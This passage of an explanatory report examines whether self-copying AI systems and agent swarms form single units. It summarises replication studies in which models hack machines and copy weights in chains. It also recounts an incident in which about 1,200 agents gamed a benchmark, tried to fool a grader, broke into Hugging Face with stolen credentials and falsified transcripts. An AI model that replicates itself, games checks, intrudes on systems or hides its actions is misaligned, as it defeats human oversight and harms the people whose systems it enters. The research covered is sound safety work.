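- Host boundary: everything that affects a claimed property either belongs to the machine or appears on an explicit list of what the host supplies. For Dalek the list has three entries, which are running programs, storing data and sending data over a network.
- Construction language: a finite set of parts and rules for combining them generates every permitted form of the machine.
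- Admissible transitions: the permitted changes are explicit, and each turns a legal machine into another legal machine.
- Rule heredity: the rules for producing a successor are part of what the successor inherits, so a later generation can have different rules.

These obligations come from the form of a proof by induction. If the first machine is legal and no permitted change can make a legal machine illegal, the machine will still be legal after a million changes, which no demonstration could establish. The first three obligations are there because the proof needs a definite idea of what a machine is and what may happen to it. The fourth matters only if changes to the rules are to count as the machine's own work. "Legal" is a weak guarantee, because a legal machine can lose its ability to reproduce or even to repair itself.

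### Von Neumann's double use of a description

For heredity, Xie goes back to a lecture that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1948 on machines that reproduce. Such a machine needs a plan of itself. It can't simply inspect its own body piece by piece, because a working body reacts and changes under inspection. But if the plan has to include a plan of the plan, it never ends. Von Neumann's way out was to use one description twice, in a machine that Xie writes as

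E = (A + B + C + D) + G

Here G describes A, B, C and D but not itself. The constructor A reads G and builds what it describes. The copier B duplicates G without reading it, and the new body receives the duplicate. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a sequence to copy.

| Symbol | Von Neumann's machine | Dalek |
|---|---|---|
| A | Constructor, which builds whatever G describes | A program that goes through G and has each part installed |
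| B | Copier, which duplicates G without interpreting it | A program that writes G unchanged into a package for the offspring |
| C | Controller, which runs A and B in order and releases the offspring | A program that runs the steps of reproduction and starts the new process |
| D | Payload, which plays no role in building or copying | A language model that writes new parts, and a compiler that tests them |
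| G | Description of A + B + C + D | A text that lists the parts and their connections, with their source code |

Dalek differs most from the original in the last two rows. Von Neumann's machine carries a payload that doesn't change the machinery, whereas the language model in Dalek can write replacements for the constructor, the copier, the controller or itself. Von Neumann also left the laws of the machine's world out of G, but Xie includes them as the source code of the runtime, the program that delivers messages and enforces the rules of membership.

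### Actors, channels and ledgers

A Dalek machine has three nested levels. An actor is a single part, usually a program that receives a message and may send others. A channel is a group of actors with a list of members, a ledger, and a "receptionist", the member that receives whatever arrives from outside. A Space is a set of channels plus one runtime. It is the smallest thing the host can start, so Xie counts one Space as one machine. Messages between channels pass through "doors", actors that only forward messages to an address.

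The ledger determines which actors are members. To install an actor, the runtime adds a "place" row containing the actor's complete source code. To remove one, it adds a "retire" row. The runtime works out the current membership by going through these rows in order. Nobody may alter a row, so replacing an actor always takes two rows, one to place the new version and one to retire the old. After a restart, the runtime rereads the ledgers and recreates every member, but anything a member held only in working memory is lost. Messages sent to an address without a member are not delivered.

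Only actors with a particular permission can have the runtime write those rows. In the standard machine, the constructor, copier and controller share a channel that has this permission. The language model and compiler are in another channel with no permissions, so they must ask the constructor to add parts. A third channel is a registry of what offspring should inherit, which also defines what the machine itself should be. The ledgers define what the machine is now, so if an accident makes them diverge from the registry, the constructor can use the registry to guide repairs. The constructor can also register something false, which Xie treats as a mutation that the offspring will have to survive.

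### Birth

Xie calls producing a new machine "spawning", but the new machine can produce others, so in this report's terms it is replication. The parent's controller gets G from the registry, the copier packs it, and the host starts a new process with a runtime and empty ledgers. The new machine has an opening called the root door, through which the parent can install parts directly. The parent uses it to build only one channel, the one with the constructor. It then sends a first message containing "start" and a copy of G. The root door is open only while no ledger contains a message, so this message closes it permanently.

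The offspring's own constructor then reads G and builds everything else. The first rows of the offspring's ledgers carry the root door's signature and later rows carry its own, so the difference stays on record. A human has to act as the parent of the first machine in a line. Xie defines an individual as the pair of description and history, (G, H), and the offspring inherits G but none of its parent's history. Two machines with identical descriptions therefore become different individuals with their first ledger entries.

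### What the runs demonstrate

In the simplest of Xie's five experiments, the experimenter asked a machine to write "hello" into a file and read it back. None of the machine's members could handle files. The language model wrote a new member to do it, the compiler rejected two drafts and accepted the third, and the constructor installed it. The new member did the job about ninety seconds after the request. When the machine reproduced, its offspring had a byte-identical copy of the member but not the file.

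In a harder experiment, the experimenter removed the controller, which left the machine unable to reproduce. The experimenter then gave the language model a specification of what a controller has to do, but not the old source code. Within four minutes the machine had a new controller, built differently from the original, and had used it to produce a child. The child used its inherited copy of the controller to produce a grandchild.

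In another experiment, three machines each built doors to the other two by following an inherited protocol. The experimenter killed one machine. A neighbour detected the loss but failed to restart the machine because the language model had written the restart command in a form the runtime did not recognize. The experimenter found the fault and sent the diagnosis as a message. The model then wrote a corrected part, the constructor swapped it in, and the neighbour restarted the dead machine. Although one machine restarted another, Xie does not count the three as one individual because they share no ledger.

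The remaining two experiments used a fixed script in place of a language model. In one, the experimenter switched a machine off and deleted one channel's ledger from the disk. When the machine restarted, the constructor compared the registry with what was left and rebuilt the channel without its history. The other experiment tested whether offspring inherit rules. The experimenter installed a controller that edited the runtime's source code while packing it for the offspring, so that each of the offspring's ledger rows would carry an extra mark. All of the child's and grandchild's rows had the mark, while the parent's rows stayed unmarked.

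These results show that the machinery works. Each experiment with a language model ran only once, so the results don't show how often such an experiment would succeed. A person also decided what to build or repair in every case, and Xie states that the machine supplies the means of change while the goals come from outside. The experimenter also made the change to the runtime, and the machine's own language model didn't rewrite the rules in any run.

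### A boundary made of records

Xie describes Dalek's membrane as one of "organization and ledger, not a computational sandbox". A member handling a message can read a file or contact a website directly. The ledger does not record such actions, and by Xie's definition they are not actions of the machine. In an early attempt at the "hello" task, for example, the file was written inside the compiler, which can run any Python code, and the machine gained no useful member.

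The gap also affects the boundary, because the list of what the host supplies does not include isolation and Dalek keeps its files apart only by convention. The experimenter damaged a machine by deleting a ledger from the disk. A member with disk access could presumably do the same, and no ledger would record who did it. Xie says that members cannot express a violation of the rules, but this is true only of the messages they send, not of everything their code can do. In the 1974 model of a cell, by contrast, a catalyst has no second way out of the ring.

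The constructor also does little to keep outsiders from changing the membership. The machine's own language model and external parties have to request new parts by the same route, and in the experiments the constructor carried out requests from both. It retired the controller at the experimenter's request and, in the test of rule heredity, installed the experimenter's replacement. Xie notes that the constructor's code could contain a policy on which requests to approve. As built, however, closing off root access only means that outsiders have to submit requests, which the constructor grants.

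The best argument for calling such a boundary self-produced, even though a designer specified it and the machines only inherit and revise it, starts from the fact that no cell designed its membrane either. A bacterium gets its first membrane from its parent, along with the genes for maintaining it, and nobody concludes that the membrane belongs to the parent. Likewise, from the second generation on, a Dalek machine gets one channel from its parent and builds the others itself. It can also pass on altered rules, which the particles in the 1974 model could not do. The machine also depends on making its own boundary. If the constructor's receptionist dies without a successor, no request for a new part can get through, including a request for a new receptionist, so the machine is stuck, like the two agents who could not collect a third signature.

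The strongest objection is about upkeep, and it holds even if all of this about origins is true. A living cell has to keep rebuilding its membrane, whereas Dalek's membership is a set of files that stay unchanged when the machine stops. Dormant spores also last for years, but an active bacterium has to maintain itself. A running Dalek has nothing to renew, because a "place" row never expires, and its constructor repairs damage only after an accident. The work doesn't need the boundary much either. Xie says plainly that membership adds nothing to what the language model and the host can compute. Without its ledgers, the machine would lose the ability to restart as the same individual and to pass on its parts.

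The argument from inheritance seems right, and it answers the objection that a designed boundary can never be self-produced, but not the objection about upkeep. Dalek makes its own members and keeps the record of them, a job that loaders and settings files do for Claude. This covers production and some repair in the five-part test, but hardly any exclusion. The missing parts seem feasible because the constructor's policy is ordinary text that the language model could rewrite. The model could change it to refuse requests from strangers and to give memberships an expiry date, like the ten-hour credentials, so that a machine that stopped renewing them would lose its members. Xie's experiments did not try either change.

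## Does copying itself make an AI system one unit or many?

Copying alone makes an AI system many units. When a bacterium divides, each new cell maintains its own membrane, and if one dies, the other carries on. Xie's Dalek machines are also separate units after copying, because a parent and its offspring keep separate ledgers. Copies can still form one system, as the cells of a human body do, but only if something besides their common origin joins them.

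In 1951, doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour, and descendants of those cells still divide in laboratories around the world. The cells all share an ancestor, but nobody regards them as one organism. If one laboratory throws its cells away, those in other laboratories are unaffected.

### Making more systems and keeping one going

Maturana and Varela left reproduction out of their definition of a living thing, because something has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. A mule is alive, although it will almost certainly never have offspring.

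A population can grow without being a unit. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If an outbreak starts with one case, the tenth generation has about R¹⁰ cases, which is 1,024 if R is 2 and practically none if R is 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to rabbits and computer worms. It works whether or not the cases support one another, and measles can spread through a city without the outbreak being a single organism.

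A body's cells also multiply by dividing, but they share resources, repair the body as a whole and control which cells belong to it. Each of these links has a weaker version that would not join parts into one unit.

Blood joins the cells of a body because the cells make it and pump it around as well as using it. Sharing a resource is not enough by itself to make one unit, since sheep on the same pasture share the grass and compete for it. For AI copies, the corresponding question is whether they maintain what they share or only use it.

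Repair differs from regrowth, though the two are easy to confuse. If a farmer shoots half the rabbits in a field, the population may soon regrow to its old number because the survivors have more to eat. Skin cells that close a wound repair the body, because they replace a particular missing part, and the rest of the body suffers if they fail.

Controlling membership is harder for a group of copies than for most groups. The human immune system attacks a kidney from a stranger but usually tolerates one from an identical twin, because it recognizes cells by type and the twin's cells are the same type. AI models with the same weights are like identical twins in this respect. A group that recognized its members by their weights would let in every other copy, so it would need something like the ten agents' credentials.

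A rough test for all these links is to switch off half of the copies and watch the rest. Removing half the cells in a flask leaves more food for the others, while removing half the cells in a body puts the others in serious trouble.

### From separate steps to a chain of copies

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the system that stores them, installing copies on other computers, and staying there for long periods. They tested five leading models of the time on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 families when given ten attempts at each task, and in 9 families on the hardest variants. Models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

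Only the fourth ability concerns keeping a system going, and it was among the weakest. The tasks also tested the abilities separately, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study, did not claim that a model that passed every part could replicate from start to finish.

By May 2026, some models could copy themselves to another computer. In the research group Palisade's study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a second computer and install a working model there, together with its harness. The researchers gave each target a single weakness and no defences. An attempt counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request.

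| Model that did the work | Whose weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |

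If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate drops to 15% and the largest Qwen's to 7%. Either way, success rates rose steeply over the year. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and GPT-5 in none of 47.

The highest figure in the table is the least relevant to self-copying. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, which stay on their companies' servers, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to install. Claude therefore produced something other than itself, which makes it more like the car factory than the bacterium.

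Replication also requires that the new system can produce further ones, and answering a request doesn't show that it can. Air and colleagues tested this separately by starting Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on machines it had set up and giving it a new target. It succeeded in 10 of 114 attempts, and in 6 of 94 at a third target, again excluding refusals. In another test, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single run, and the researchers ended it after the third copy.

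The chain is good evidence of replication under easy conditions. The prompt named the target, and every machine had a processor powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues say that finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. The study also tested whether models can replicate when told to, so it doesn't show whether they would do so unasked.

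The chain is very weak evidence of a single larger system. Each machine ended up with its own weights, harness and prompt, and needed nothing from the others. If someone had switched off the Finnish machine after the last copy started, the one in India would have kept running. Air and colleagues warn that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. A system whose parts need one another does have points at which someone can stop it. The copies' independence makes them dangerous, and it also counts against treating them as parts of one system.

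The agents within each attempt depended on each other more than the finished copies did. The Qwen agent that broke into a target had to start a subagent to handle installation, and neither could complete the job alone. More of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's attempts failed at this handover than at any other stage. It gained full control of the target in 64% of the attempts it didn't refuse, but its subagent found the model files in only 26%.

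Some self-copying programs share a resource after they spread. In the prototype described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a copy on a machine with a suitable processor can run the language model locally, and agents on other machines can connect to it. In an experiment with five such machines and 32 attempts, ordinary copies started successfully in 93.8% of attempts, and copies that also had to provide the model did so in 68.8%.

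An agent that borrows its model from another copy stops when that copy goes offline, unless it can find another provider. This makes the worm somewhat more like one system than the chain of Qwens is. But the dependence is one-way, because the provider can run without its borrowers. It would be mutual only if the borrowers also helped keep the provider running, for example by restoring it after a crash.

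### Fifteen television boxes and eight devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic on cheap household electronics. They suggest that small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens, perhaps with a doubling time of days. The results of their several tests support different answers to whether copying makes an AI system one unit or many.

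In one test, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a single model across all of them. The model had 26 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each box held two of them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about one every two and a half seconds.

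Here fifteen machines ran a single instance of the model. Every token has to pass through every layer, so losing one machine would stop the model unless a spare held the same two layers. The machines were one system by the test of switching off half of them. But the researchers had split the model across the machines and connected them, and nothing had copied itself.

Other tests looked at individual steps of replication. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, though it installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. According to Zhou and Freeman, models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

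For a complete run, the researchers used GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, on a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, one of which carried the program at the start. The program spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the researchers treat this result as an upper bound because the devices could be entered without a password. He also quotes their conclusion, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

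The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The objection is sound, since the devices received an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while GLM-5.2 spread it. If someone had disconnected GLM-5.2, the Llamas could still have answered questions, but they were too weak to keep spreading reliably. The trials still show that the steps work together when a capable enough model directs them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and a small model that did so could copy its own weights as it spread.

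The objection also affects whether to count one unit or many. All eight devices relied on one model that none of them contained, so the result resembles a single agent setting up eight workstations at least as much as a family of eight agents. If a small model could direct its own spread, its copies would not share this dependence and would be as separate as Palisade's.

Copies can also be connected through what they write down. In one of the Anthropic tests, when an agent got stuck, a fresh instance replaced it and received its notes and error messages. The first generation of a 9-billion-parameter model got the software running in 45% of attempts, and later generations did so in 61% to 84%, although the weights stayed the same. The notes connected the instances in only one direction, since later instances could not help earlier ones. If instances running at the same time all wrote to one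 notebook and relied on it, they would be more like the ten agents with their shared record.

The researchers also estimated what a very large network could run. Criminals had once gained control of more than two million devices, many of them television boxes of this kind. At fifteen boxes per instance, that many devices could run about 133,000 instances, which the researchers call a "digital slime mold". Some slime moulds live as separate cells and gather into one body when food runs short. The fifteen boxes running each instance would depend on one another, but no group would depend on any other. Unless the groups also began to replace each other's lost boxes, they would remain 133,000 separate systems rather than form a single one, as the slime mould comparison implies.

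### A text that a model both learns and runs

Copying a file of weights is only one way for a language model to reproduce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five.

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Where differences come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The exact weights | Nowhere | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | A text with the instructions for training | Errors in writing out the text | Replicates, and selection improves it |
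| Using the weights as the genome | Slightly altered weights | Random changes during copying | Breaks down, stops changing, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Copies the text almost exactly but loses much of the knowledge |
| Copying and then training further | The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the training texts | Not tested |

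In the second mode, the genome is a text used in two ways, following the scheme that Xie also took from von Neumann. A parent model writes out the text when prompted with "Let there be life!". A program that Hintze calls "the box" then runs the text as code, which builds a new, untrained model. The new model is trained on the same text, so it learns to write it out too. The box then prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats.

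The model chooses each character at random according to its learned probabilities, and its occasional errors are the mutations. The first genome was 1,791 bytes long. In each of three generations, Hintze took 20 offspring texts, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If errors occurred independently at each byte, that would correspond to roughly one error in 5,000 bytes.

All the inexact copies failed, because almost any change to computer code breaks it. To see whether offspring could inherit a harmless error, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. In one offspring, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its own offspring had the same mistake.

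Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this genome as Hintze's programming assistant. Hintze tested whether other models could write one by giving them a description of the box and up to five rounds to correct their mistakes. A genome passed if it produced offspring that could reproduce. Five of nine flagship models succeeded. Of the other four, Grok 4.7 and Nemotron 3 Ultra failed, one model was unavailable, and Anthropic's content filter blocked Hintze's direct request to Opus 5.5. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, also succeeded. None of the eighteen compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

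Hintze then tested selection with a genome that copied itself badly, producing exact copies only 5.5% of the time. In a population of 100, each organism received the same budget of computation, B. It spent an amount C on its own training and a fixed amount R on each offspring, so it could have

k = ⌊(B − C) / R⌋

offspring, where the brackets mean rounding down. With B at 40, R at 1 and C at 15.6, the first organism could have 24. Within 16 generations, the rate of exact copying rose to 92%, mostly through two mutations that spread to every organism still able to reproduce.

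The population evolved, but it did not act as a unit, as an earlier version of the experiment shows. In that version, the organisms that trained fastest had the best chance of becoming parents. One mutant's genome was so damaged that it hardly trained its model at all, which made it extremely fast. It was chosen 99 times out of 100 in generation 17, its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Hintze's population had no mechanism for excluding the mutant, whereas a body has defences, though imperfect ones, against cells that harm it by multiplying.

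Exact copying of weights rules out evolution because selection requires differences between variants, and identical copies have none. Hintze also found that selection can lead to exact copying. In the third mode, the model writes a program that copies its weights with small random changes. Most changes that have an effect are harmful, so a lineage that stops making them has an advantage. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, a mutation turned the line of code that altered the weights into a comment. Those populations then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

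This argument covers the weights, and Anthropic's test with inherited notes suggests a way around it. The weights never changed in that test, but later instances did better because of what earlier ones had written. If the notes are part of the thing that reproduces, it has heritable differences after all. If they are part of its surroundings, the lineage is a series of identical copies in a steadily improving environment. Whether exact copies can evolve therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary, which copying doesn't determine.

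Hintze thinks language models come close to meeting the autopoietic definition of life because they already write code and data for training other models. He adds that each model has a boundary, since it is a file on some machine, but that unlike a cell, it does not build that boundary itself.

Hintze's own experiments support this. The box lets each organism write only to its own folder and stops it from reading the others', which keeps the hundred organisms separate and prevents an offspring from simply copying its parent's file. The box also recognizes a new model only if it is named "offspring.model". One mutant's genome saved its model as "ox.tering.model", so that model didn't count as offspring. Hintze responds to a related worry, that such models depend on machines they didn't make, by pointing out that every organism needs an environment. Even if he is right, these organisms do nothing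 to keep themselves separate.

### Pando and its trunks

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after an aspen grove in Utah whose roughly 47,000 trunks are genetically identical and share a connected root system, so the grove can be counted as many trees or as one organism. Kulveit argues that much thinking about AI safety borrows its idea of an individual from humans, for whom the question of what counts as one hardly arises because a person's body, mind and motivation stay together. With an AI model, the weights, the character that a company has trained it to play and a single conversation can be separated. Anyone who says that an AI schemes, preserves its goals or wants to escape the data centre is assuming that "an AI" refers to something definite.

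In the Palisade study, when Claude installed Qwen's weights on another machine, Claude's own weights stayed where they were. When Qwen installed its own weights, the original instance also stayed where it was, and a second instance started elsewhere. The instance that did the copying did not move, so "Qwen escaped" is an awkward description, even though it is a natural one.

Identical weights correspond to the aspens' identical genes, and they are a poor guide to which agents work together. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to translate the same shared program into a different programming language. The instances ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. This shows that sharing weights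 is not enough to make instances act as one, though it doesn't show that copies tend to fight, because the researchers had given them incompatible tasks.

The members of a team don't need the same weights either. Arbel and colleagues point out that a "single" AI agent is already often a group of instances running on several models. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes how training could produce such a team, by letting Claude and GPT take turns writing and rewarding them as if they were one player. In another of its examples, two instances of GPT solve different parts of a mathematical problem and are rewarded only if their combined answer is right. They have the same model and the same reward, but neither sees the other's work.

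Pando's roots would be a better basis for the comparison than its genes. An aspen trunk draws water from the roots, and its leaves make sugar that feeds them, so the trunks help maintain the roots they share. A cutting planted in another valley has the same genes but takes no part in this exchange. Instances of a commercial model also share something physical, because a company can load one set of weights onto its chips and use it for many conversations at once. If the company removes those weights, all the conversations stop. But unlike aspen trunks, the conversations do nothing to maintain what they share or one another, and the company keeps the chips running.

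Copying itself to another machine does not make such an instance part of a larger self-maintaining system. Like a plant grown from a cutting, the new copy is separate. It has its own weights and no longer depends even on shared ones. A group of copies could later build connections of its own, and researchers could test for them by extending Palisade's chain in two ways. They could switch off one of the four machines and see whether the others restored it because their work required it. They could also start a fifth, identical Qwen that no member had admitted and see whether the four refused to work with it. The published chain tested reproduction, and its copies had no common task that would have given them a reason to restore a member or refuse an outsider.

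## Did agents that recruited one another form a collective with its own boundary?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, in July 2026 formed a collective, but there is no good evidence that it had its own boundary. The agents divided the work, often respected one another's stop signals and sometimes gave up their own tasks to help the group. But as far as anyone has reported, they accepted every agent that turned up.

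OpenAI had launched all the agents and meant each to work alone, but they found a shared channel and recruited one another into a common effort. The incident is therefore a good test of whether a collective can make its own boundary when someone else created its members.

### Twelve hundred agents on one board

Two reports came out on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI for the evaluation group METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. The other is OpenAI's own technical report.

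The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on July 7. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used in the way the task required. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were more likely to join the discussion.

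At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 asked on the shared channel for help with an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to what Wijk and colleagues call the message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most or all of the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

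Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. However, they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way. Over the following days, they mostly tried to fool that grader, and they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first night and received full marks.

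### Founders, managers and recruits

An agent that came across the message board could easily join by picking a name, often based on its task, and posting a message. On finding the board, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Some newcomers asked for help with their own tasks, and many joined projects already under way. Agents with identical tasks formed what they called "exact task teams".

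The founder does not seem to have known its role. It thought the others had discovered messaging by themselves at the same time. About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent with the same task but a much larger compute budget arrived and named itself PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace a detail that OpenAI removed.) The founder sent this agent its notes so it could take over the research.

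PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. On July 9 it sent about 20% of all the assignments on the board. By July 11 its share had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators became active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and the investigators found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It was an important manager, but it did not run the whole board or lead the attack on Hugging Face.

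The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. They used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, "VETO" to block a proposal, and "STOP" to call a halt. The "owner" of a shared item was the agent responsible for it. The rules worked unevenly. One agent kept to a hold even though it could see many others breaking it. Another proposed a risky step, gave others on the board about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

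No human seems to have designed any of this, and the personal mailbox shows how a convention could develop. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever left a message there. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long to read comfortably. Agents that shared its task started using its mailbox, and other agents then copied the practice.

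Some projects needed agents to risk failing their own tasks. In PHASEONE[big], long-running agents serving as recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could end their runs. One volunteer announced such an experiment and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, the other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

Another agent promised to take part, reasoning "We should obey collective", and later tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, and it appears to have done so. These agents gave up less than it may seem, because many thought the grader would reject their work anyway. Agent 49903, which had invented one kind of risky experiment, removed its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the experiment too dangerous to its task.

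When the attack began on July 11, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found an interest in the grader in 97 cases, a direct assignment in 25, and a wish to help peers or the collective in 21. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they all wanted the same thing, and orders and loyalty mattered less. (Whether a goal that each member has for itself is also the group's goal is a separate question.)

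Refusals were rare. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The investigators mention no penalty for any agent that refused.

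### What the investigators could see

OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI also removed some details before publication, but the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

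The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts.

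The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but none of the searches was designed to find agents that turned others away. One covered team structures, though the investigators had no time to use much of what it found. The absence of reported expulsions is therefore weaker evidence than if they had looked for them. Still, they followed many arrivals closely and would probably have noticed if newcomers had routinely needed anyone's approval.

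### Applying the test

The first part of the five-part test for a membership boundary is whether the members produce the means of admission. To take part in the board, an agent needed only access to the channel and some idea of its purpose. OpenAI's systems provided the access, and earlier agents' messages showed newcomers how to use the channel. No member had to approve newcomers, and there was no membership list. OpenAI later identified the agents involved by searching transcripts for signs that they had used the board.

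The agents came closest to meeting this condition on July 13. One agent had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted, and a different agent noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone". Some agents then began to sign their messages digitally. Each published a key under its name, which others could use to check its later signatures. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages in total.

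Such a signature shows that two messages come from the same sender, but not that the sender belongs to the group. Each agent made its own key, no existing member had to vouch for it, and an outsider could have made one just as easily. If current key-holders had needed to countersign every new key, the scheme would have resembled the ten-hour credentials.

The next condition is that the means of admission decide who takes part. Access to the board did this to some extent, since an agent that never found it could hardly join the common projects, and only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents did. The keys had much less effect on who took part, because agents used them mainly to decide whose instructions to trust, and an agent without a key could still post. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

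The board falls furthest short on exclusion. Neither report describes an agent being refused or expelled. One agent found its work overwritten despite a hold and suspected a "reckless or malign" participant, but it planned only to restore the work and post a veto. Another considered keeping a method off the board for a while, partly so that the rest of the swarm would not use it, but this would have withheld the method without excluding anyone from the group.

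*When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that we should pay attention when models call themselves a swarm, because a model's view of itself matters. The agents wrote about "peers" and "the collective", but they seem to have used these words for any agent they met on the board, so the words did not separate accepted agents from others.

The agents' language may have kept human outsiders away, but it came from the models and tasks that OpenAI had supplied. Their messages were long strings of abbreviations, and the investigators found many of them hard to understand out of context. Agents often understood them at once, possibly because they were running on the same or similar models and working on similar tasks. The language would therefore not exclude an outside agent with the same background.

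There is more evidence of repair, although the agents were not repairing a boundary. Their computing environments sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which also erased the agents' recent memory. Some agents seem to have kept backup notes on the board for this reason. One found messages it had written but could not remember sending.

In another case, a team's shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but under the team's rules only the owner could restore it. The teammate looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. This was repair in a stricter sense than rabbits repopulating a field, because a member replaced a particular missing part and followed the group's own precedent. However, the part was a tool, and restoring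 it did not affect who belonged to the team.

The last condition is that the collective fails if its boundary does. This can't be tested directly because there was no working boundary to remove, but the agents certainly depended on the channel. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached some of the results alone, partly because certain experiments produced their results only after the agent running them had finished. But depending on a shared channel is different from depending on a barrier that keeps others out. Leaving the channel open probably helped, since every newcomer brought more computation and perhaps a new idea. In this respect the channel resembles Battle's catalyst, which worked faster without a ring around it.

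The impersonation on July 13 suggests that openness was beginning to cause problems. If false orders had become common, the agents might have needed to check who was giving orders, and their signatures might have developed into a real membership system. But the impersonation was accidental, and the agents had managed without signatures for more than four days. On the evidence available, the board partly meets the condition about who takes part and does not meet the other four.

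### Members made by somebody else

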